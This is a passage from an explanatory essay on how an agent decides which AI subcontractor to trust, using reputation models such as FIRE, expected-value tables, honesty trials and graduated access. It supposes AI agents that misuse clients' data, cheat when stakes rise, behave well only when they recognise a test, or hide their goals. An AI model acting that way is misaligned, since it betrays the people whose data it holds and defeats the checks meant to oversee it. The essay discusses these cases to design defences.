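Suppose A has switched to a new model since completing its jobs. The delegator could ignore the old record, but some of it may still be relevant, because A might have kept the same instructions and tools. If the delegator counts each old result as one fifth of a new one, A's three successes and two failures on hard jobs become 0.6 and 0.4:

(0.6 + 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 + 2) = 1.6 ÷ 3 = 0.53

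The delegator's estimate for A falls from 0.57 to 0.53, which lowers the expected value of A's work by about 4. The change is small because the delegator had learned little about A from five jobs. If B had switched models, the same discount would have lowered B's estimate from 0.83 to 0.70.

One fifth is a guess at how much the old results still matter. The delegator could improve the guess by giving the new version a private test and, if A can still run the old version, comparing the two on the same invoices.

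Discounting also helps agents with bad records. An agent with one success and nine failures has an estimate of 0.17, which rises to 0.30 if the delegator accepts that the agent's model has changed. An operator could therefore announce an upgrade as a mild form of whitewashing. To prevent this, the delegator needs a way to check both what changed and who is responsible for the agent.

Hu and colleagues propose binding an agent's reputation to its configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory would reset the reputation and require a new evaluation. A cryptographic proof could confirm the configuration without revealing its details. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the right level of detail for the binding is an open question. If every change in memory counted, an agent that remembers its clients would lose its reputation after each job. A full reset could also discourage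 operators from fixing faults, so partly discounting the reputation seems better for small changes.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose identifying an agent in four ways:

- **Algorithm.** The record lists the agent's version and configuration, along with a hash of its model, which is a short code that changes if the model file changes.
- **Behaviour.** It tracks measurements such as response time and how often the agent refuses requests.
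- **Cryptographic key.** The agent signs its messages with a private key, so others can't easily impersonate it.
- **Delegation.** Signed certificates name the agent's human owner and set out what the agent may do and for how long.

The hash alone can't identify an agent, because many agents run the same model. It also doesn't prove that the listed model produced a particular answer. Ramil and colleagues leave protected hardware out of their design so that it will work on more systems, and they rely on changes in behaviour to detect a swapped model. In their example, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220. Someone could have replaced the model, or the server may be busy. A substitute with similar speed and refusal rates could go undetected.

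Naming an owner is more useful against whitewashing, because a bad record can then follow the owner to its next agent. Hu and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run and humans would own. Such a corporation could sign contracts, hold property and go to court, so a client could sue it even if the AI system made all the decisions.

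It therefore seems sensible to attach evidence of ability to the agent's configuration and evidence of dishonesty to its owner. A new model may be much better or worse at checking invoices, but an owner that sold a client's data could do so again with any model. After the upgrade, the delegator should discount A's old results but not any earlier misuse of data by A's owner.

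## Combining the five signals into one hiring decision

The delegator has to turn all this evidence into a single choice. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) addressed this problem long before language-model agents existed. Its method, FIRE, helps an agent choose a service provider in an open system, where agents have different owners and can join or leave freely.

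### How FIRE combines its sources

FIRE uses four sources of evidence and gives each a weight:

| Source | What it contains | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | The agent's own ratings of the provider | 2 |
| Role-based rules | Beliefs set by the agent's owner, such as "expect honesty from agents with the same owner" | 2 |
| Witness reports | Ratings that the agent collects from others | 1 |
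| Certified references | Signed ratings that the provider chooses to show | 0.5 |

Ratings run from −1 to +1. For each source, FIRE calculates a mean that favours recent ratings, then estimates how reliable that mean is:

reliability = (1 − 0.5^n) × (1 − d ÷ 2)

Here n is the total weight of the ratings, with a fresh rating counting as 1, and d is their average distance from the mean. One fresh rating has a reliability of 0.5, and two that agree have 0.75. The overall score combines the sources:

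trust = sum of (weight × reliability × mean) ÷ sum of (weight × reliability)

Suppose an agent has given a provider one fresh rating of −1, and one witness reports a fresh +1. The agent's own rating has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the witness's has a weight of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the score is (−1 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = −0.33. A source with no ratings has zero reliability and is ignored, so FIRE can still score a provider from the remaining sources.

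Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, about half of them bad or unpredictable. Each job gave the client between −10 and +10. By their tenth job, clients using FIRE gained 5.5 on average, compared with 3.6 for clients using SPORAS, an older system that pools everyone's ratings into one central score. Clients who chose at random did worst. Service quality depended partly on the client's location, so a client's own experience was more relevant than a stranger's, and SPORAS did not account for this.

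Certified references had the lowest weight but made a large difference early on. In another run, clients that relied only on their own experience and witness reports gained 2.6 on their tenth job, while those that also saw references gained 5.9. References helped because new clients could get them at once, without searching for witnesses.

However, Huynh and colleagues assumed that every agent reported honestly. In a registry where a false endorsement costs a fraction of a cent, references could do more harm than good. Other methods try to deal with false reports. *Reputation*, a review of such systems by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2016), describes one called TRAVOS, which gives less weight to witnesses whose past reports didn't match what happened later.

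### Separating failure from cheating

A delegator that keeps a single overall score for a subcontractor can't tell whether the subcontractor tried and failed or never intended to do the job properly. *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (Smith and desJardins, 2005) splits reputation into competence, the probability that an agent succeeds at what it intends to do, and integrity, its commitment to protecting its reputation. That commitment depends on how long the agent expects the relationship to last.

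They used a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both cheat, each earns 1. A player that cheats a cooperative partner earns 5, and the partner earns nothing. In each round, these payoffs are multiplied by a random stake that averages 1. The stake is usually small but occasionally very large, so a player can cooperate for many rounds and then cheat when the stake is high.

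Let γ be the probability, as a player sees it, that the game will continue for another round. Suppose the player expects a partner it cheats never to cooperate again, and compares one betrayal now with cooperating throughout. With a current stake of M and average stakes later, the two choices are worth:

cooperating = 3M + 3γ ÷ (1 − γ)

cheating = 5M + γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Cheating is worth more when M, the stake as a multiple of the average, is greater than γ ÷ (1 − γ). A player with γ = 0.9 therefore cheats only when the stake is over nine times the average, about once in 8,000 rounds. A player with γ = 0.8 cheats when it is over four times the average, about once in 55 rounds.

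This may explain the results. When players always succeeded at what they intended and γ was 0.9, players that used these estimates did no better than those that copied their partner's last move. At 0.8, players that took their own γ into account soon replaced all the others. But when competence also fell to 0.8, copying the partner's last move worked best. Smith and desJardins attribute this to their assumption that a player never forgives, which works badly when partners sometimes fail by accident.

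The players in those tests were given accurate estimates. In *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents*, Smith and desJardins (2009) later had agents learn both values during the game by comparing several hypotheses about the other player. They report that this worked well against a variety of opponents.

A delegator could do something similar with job records. Suppose an agent succeeds at eight cheap jobs and fails at two expensive ones. One hypothesis is that the agent is honest and succeeds 80% of the time on any job. Another is that it succeeds 95% of the time on cheap jobs but cheats on 95% of expensive ones. This record is about 89 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the agent deserves much more suspicion than its overall success rate suggests.

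But if the expensive jobs were also harder, an honest agent with limited skill could have the same record. Agent A may be one, since both of its failures were on hard jobs. More job results wouldn't help distinguish cheating from limited skill unless some of the jobs were easy but valuable, or hard but worth little to a cheat.

An agent can be committed to a long relationship without having compatible goals. Hazard and Singh prove in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce* that, under certain assumptions, the value a rational agent places on future income directly measures its trustworthiness. However, a patient agent that works for a supplier could still leak the delegator's contract terms if it expected nobody to find out.

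### The expected value of each candidate

Let q be the probability that a candidate with compatible goals gets the hard reconciliation right, and let a be the probability that its goals are compatible. The values of q come from A's and B's hard jobs and C's test, and the values of a come from the candidates' conduct. Correct work is worth 100, and misuse of the data costs 500. If q and a are independent, hiring a candidate is worth:

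value = 100qa − 500(1 − a)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, q | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Compatibility, a | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Plain average of q and a | 0.765 | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| Expected gain from correct work | 54.7 | 80.5 | 85.5 |
| Expected loss from misuse | 20.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| Expected value | 34.7 | 65.5 | 35.5 |

B is the best choice by a wide margin, although C has the highest average. Even if C were certain to do the work correctly, hiring it would be worth only 90 − 50 = 40. A and C are so close that their order depends on rounding.

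The plain average misleads because it treats a point of competence as equal in value to a point of compatibility. For B, one more percentage point of competence adds about 1 to the expected value, while one more point of compatibility adds almost 6. An average that gave compatibility six times the weight of competence would rank the candidates correctly, but those weights would be wrong for a job with different stakes.

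FIRE's weights don't solve this problem because they represent how much to rely on each source, not how much harm each kind of failure does. FIRE can keep separate scores for quality and honesty but has no rule for trading one against the other. Taylor and colleagues note that a system can combine several scores into one by taking a weighted average. The lack of such a rule mattered less in FIRE's simulated market, where a client could lose no more from the worst provider than it could gain from the best.

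The delegator can rule out A without knowing the stakes, because B is better on both measures. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle to cost, speed, quality and privacy, and recommend choosing only options that no other option beats overall. Choosing between B and C does require an estimate of the possible loss:

| Cost of misuse | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7 | 80.5 | 85.5 | C |
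| 50 | 52.7 | 79.0 | 80.5 | C |
| 100 | 50.7 | 77.5 | 75.5 | B |
| 500 | 34.7 | 65.5 | 35.5 | B |
| 1,000 | 14.7 | 50.5 | −14.5 | B |
| 3,000 | −65.3 | −9.5 | −214.5 | Nobody |

C is best if the loss from misuse would be less than about 71, and B is best from there up to about 2,700. Above that, the delegator should do the work itself or leave it undone.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

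Among other simplifications, the formula treats an incompatible agent as certain to misuse the data and gives it no credit for correct work. If such an agent would do the work as well as any other, the values rise to 37 for A, 68 for B and 45 for C, and B is still the best choice.

The formula also assumes that wrong work is worthless but does no further harm. If each wrong reconciliation by a compatible agent cost the delegator another 50, B would still be worth more than C, at 57 against 33. The formula leaves out the price of the work too, but B could charge almost 30 more than C and remain the better choice.

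B's lead depends much more on its one honest trial. If an incompatible agent would have had a 50% chance of recognising that trial, B's compatibility is 0.93 and its value falls to 42, which is still above C's. If such an agent would certainly have recognised it, B's compatibility stays at 0.90, its value falls to 25, and C becomes the best choice. C overtakes B when B's compatibility is below about 0.92.

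The choice also depends on the delegator's starting estimate. If it had initially been more than about 97% sure that each candidate was compatible, it would have chosen C, because B's honest trial would have added little. A delegator that trusts most strangers will therefore tend to choose on skill.

Competence and compatibility may also be related. If more capable agents are better at hiding their goals, a high test score is a reason to examine an agent's conduct more closely, but not to distrust it by default.

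Finally, expected value assumes that the delegator can absorb a loss of 500. If that loss would put it out of business, even B's 3% risk may be too high, which is why Castelfranchi and Falcone set a separate limit on acceptable damage.

### What another trial is worth

The delegator could gather more evidence before deciding. Another skill test for C wouldn't help at this stage, because even a perfect score wouldn't make C the best choice. But if C went through a trial in which it could gain by cheating and didn't cheat, it might become the best choice.

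Using the same probabilities as before, a compatible C acts honestly in the trial with probability 0.99 and an incompatible one with probability 0.30. The chance of an honest result is:

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.92

An honest result raises C's compatibility to 0.97 and its value to about 77, which is 11.6 more than B's. If C cheats, the delegator hires B, as it would have done without the trial. The trial is therefore worth 0.92 × 11.6, or about 11, and the delegator shouldn't pay more than that for it.

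The trial would be worth much less if C might recognise it as a trial. If an incompatible C had an even chance of recognising it, an honest result would raise C's value only to about 53. This is below B's 65.5, so neither result would change the decision and the trial would be worth nothing.

A second trial of B can be as valuable as a first trial of C, even though B is already the favourite. There is about a 3% chance that B would cheat in that trial, and hiring it after that would have an expected value of around −316. Switching to C, which is worth 35.5, would be better by about 350, so the second trial is worth about 0.03 × 350, or roughly 11. It should use a different temptation from B's earlier trial.

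If C passes its trial, its skill matters again. C is then better than B only if its true success rate is above 83%, so the delegator should now test it privately on hard invoices. The delegator could save money by running both tests on the same batch of invented invoices.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard stops high skill from making up for doubtful goals. The formula can supply one, since hiring a candidate is worthwhile only if its value is positive:

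a > 5 ÷ (5 + q)

Even a candidate that always does the work correctly needs a compatibility of at least 0.83 to be worth hiring, and A needs at least 0.90. If A could not have gained by cheating on any of its fifty jobs, its compatibility is only 0.90, and hiring it is worth about 1.

The delegator could also set a stricter standard. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that compares a proposed job with the circumstances of an agent's past failures. If they are similar enough, the agent's trust score becomes zero, regardless of its record elsewhere. This rule would have excluded a subcontractor that had once leaked confidential prices, even if it had since completed hundreds of jobs without complaint.

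However, a fixed standard does not adjust for how much is at stake. Requiring a compatibility of 0.95 would exclude C from every job, including those with a possible loss of 50, where C is the best choice. A strict rule also gives rivals a reason to lie, because one false complaint could exclude a competitor. It therefore seems best to exclude candidates automatically only for misconduct that the delegator has verified, and to treat other complaints as evidence.

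### Evidence from the same source

Combining signals can create false confidence if several of them come from the same event. In FIRE, the client and the provider both keep a copy of each rating, so another agent can receive the same rating twice, as a witness report from the client and as a certified reference from the provider.

In the earlier example, an agent's own rating of −1 and a witness's +1 gave a score of −0.33. If the provider also presents the witness's rating as a reference, that rating adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the positive side, and the score rises to −0.14. FIRE's measure of overall reliability also rises, from 0.27 to 0.32, although the agent has learned nothing new.

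The error can be much larger when the delegator multiplies odds. Suppose three agents that have heard about B's honest trial vouch for its honesty. If the delegator counts their statements as three more honest trials, it will raise B's compatibility from 0.97 to 0.999 and reduce the expected loss from about 15 to 0.5, even though there has been only one trial.

Sources can also overlap partially. If n ratings all have the same correlation r with each other, their average is only as informative as this many independent ratings:

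n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between C's 200 endorsements were 0.1, they would be worth about 10 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, only about two. The endorsements could be correlated even if 200 different agents wrote them in good faith, for example if many of those agents had read C's test score or ran on the same language model.

The delegator should therefore trace each piece of evidence to the event it describes and count each event once. If it can't identify the event, it could calculate the decision with and without the evidence. Here C's endorsements don't change the decision, because they could raise only its competence estimate, and even perfect competence wouldn't be enough.

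### Giving newcomers a chance

A delegator that always hires the best-known candidate will never learn whether an unknown one is better. In the FIRE tests, clients sometimes chose a provider they knew nothing about. The probability depended on how the best known provider compared with the average one, and on a "temperature" T that fell over time:

chance of trying an unknown provider = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((best known − average) ÷ T))

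If the best known provider is worth 5 and the average one is worth 1, a client tries an unknown provider 27% of the time when T is 4 and 2% of the time when T is 1. Clients therefore explored a lot at first and then mostly returned to the providers they liked. This risk was acceptable because a bad choice lost them at most 10, but picking an unknown agent at random would be reckless if the job involved giving it the delegator's confidential contracts.

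A small first job limits that risk. Suppose the delegator gives C a part of the work worth 10, using contracts whose misuse would cost 10. On average, hiring C for this part is worth only 0.2 less than hiring B, a small loss in return for learning how well C works on real invoices.

Doing a small job honestly would reveal much less about C's goals, since an agent waiting for something worth stealing would do the same. C should therefore still have to pass a realistic trial before it receives the full data.

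The delegator can also judge a newcomer by the records of similar agents. Taylor and colleagues describe methods that start from such comparisons and rely on them less as the delegator gains direct experience. For instance, if other agents from the same operator succeeded at 80% of hard jobs, the delegator could start a newcomer at 0.80 instead of 0.50. If that starting point counts as two jobs, one failure would lower it to 1.6 ÷ 3 = 0.53. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a newcomer could also join an organisation that guarantees its members' work, provided the delegator recognises the guarantee.

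### Reducing the possible loss

The delegator can give the subcontractor less to misuse instead of searching for a more trustworthy candidate. Suppose it replaces the suppliers' names in the contracts, which lowers the loss from misuse from 500 to 50. B's value rises from 65.5 to 79.0 and C's from 35.5 to 80.5, so C becomes the best choice. C's new value is 15 more than B's original value, a larger gain than the delegator would expect from either trial.

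Restrictions can make the work harder. For example, an agent that can't see which contracts belong to the same supplier may miss a discount. But hiring C under the restriction would still be better than hiring B without one unless C's success rate fell from 95% to below about 78%.

Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks needing little background information are easier to separate and give to less trusted agents. The delegator could let C match individual charges to individual clauses while B handles anything that requires a whole contract. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend being ready to replace a subcontractor during a job if its performance drops, while allowing for the overhead of switching.

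A delegator can implement graduated authority, giving agents more access as they earn trust, by limiting its expected loss. If the limit is 15, it can give B, which has a 3% chance of being incompatible, data whose misuse would cost up to 500, since 0.03 × 500 = 15. C has a 10% chance of being incompatible, so its limit is 150. After one honest trial, C's limit would also rise to about 500.

If tight restrictions make cheating impossible, an agent's good behaviour under them is weak evidence about its goals. A rule that removed restrictions after a fixed number of successful jobs would eventually give every competent agent full access, including one that had planned to misuse it from the start. The delegator could instead expand access in small steps, each with a realistic chance to cheat.

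### Separate records and stronger checks

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for software agents that includes several of these ideas. After each task, the system would record the result, how it was checked, how strong that check was and whether anyone later disputed it. Each agent would have a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, such as debugging or security auditing, and recent results with stronger checks would count for more.

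AgentReputation gives the example of a client who needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has succeeded at 92% of 500 debugging tasks, but only automated scanners checked its ten security tasks. The other has done 50 debugging tasks and succeeded at 85% of 30 security audits, all reviewed by experts. A single pooled score would probably favour the first agent, but AgentReputation would ignore the debugging record and choose the second.

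A "policy engine" would then use the relevant card to decide how much access an agent gets, how thoroughly to check its work and how large a deposit it must pay. It could refuse to hire the first agent for the audit or require a larger deposit from it. A new agent might have to pay more, work on isolated tasks at first or complete a demonstration.

Like AI-Work's separate reputations, the cards would have to distinguish easy jobs from hard ones. A violation might also need to appear on the cards for other kinds of work. An agent that stole data during a debugging job shouldn't have a clean record when it applies for a security audit.

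AgentReputation also only ranks checks by strength. An expert review counts for more than an automated test, but the system has no number for how much more, and it would need one to combine their results. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that measuring strength is an unsolved problem. AgentReputation is a conceptual proposal that hasn't been tried, so there is no evidence yet that its cards and policies would lead to better hiring decisions.
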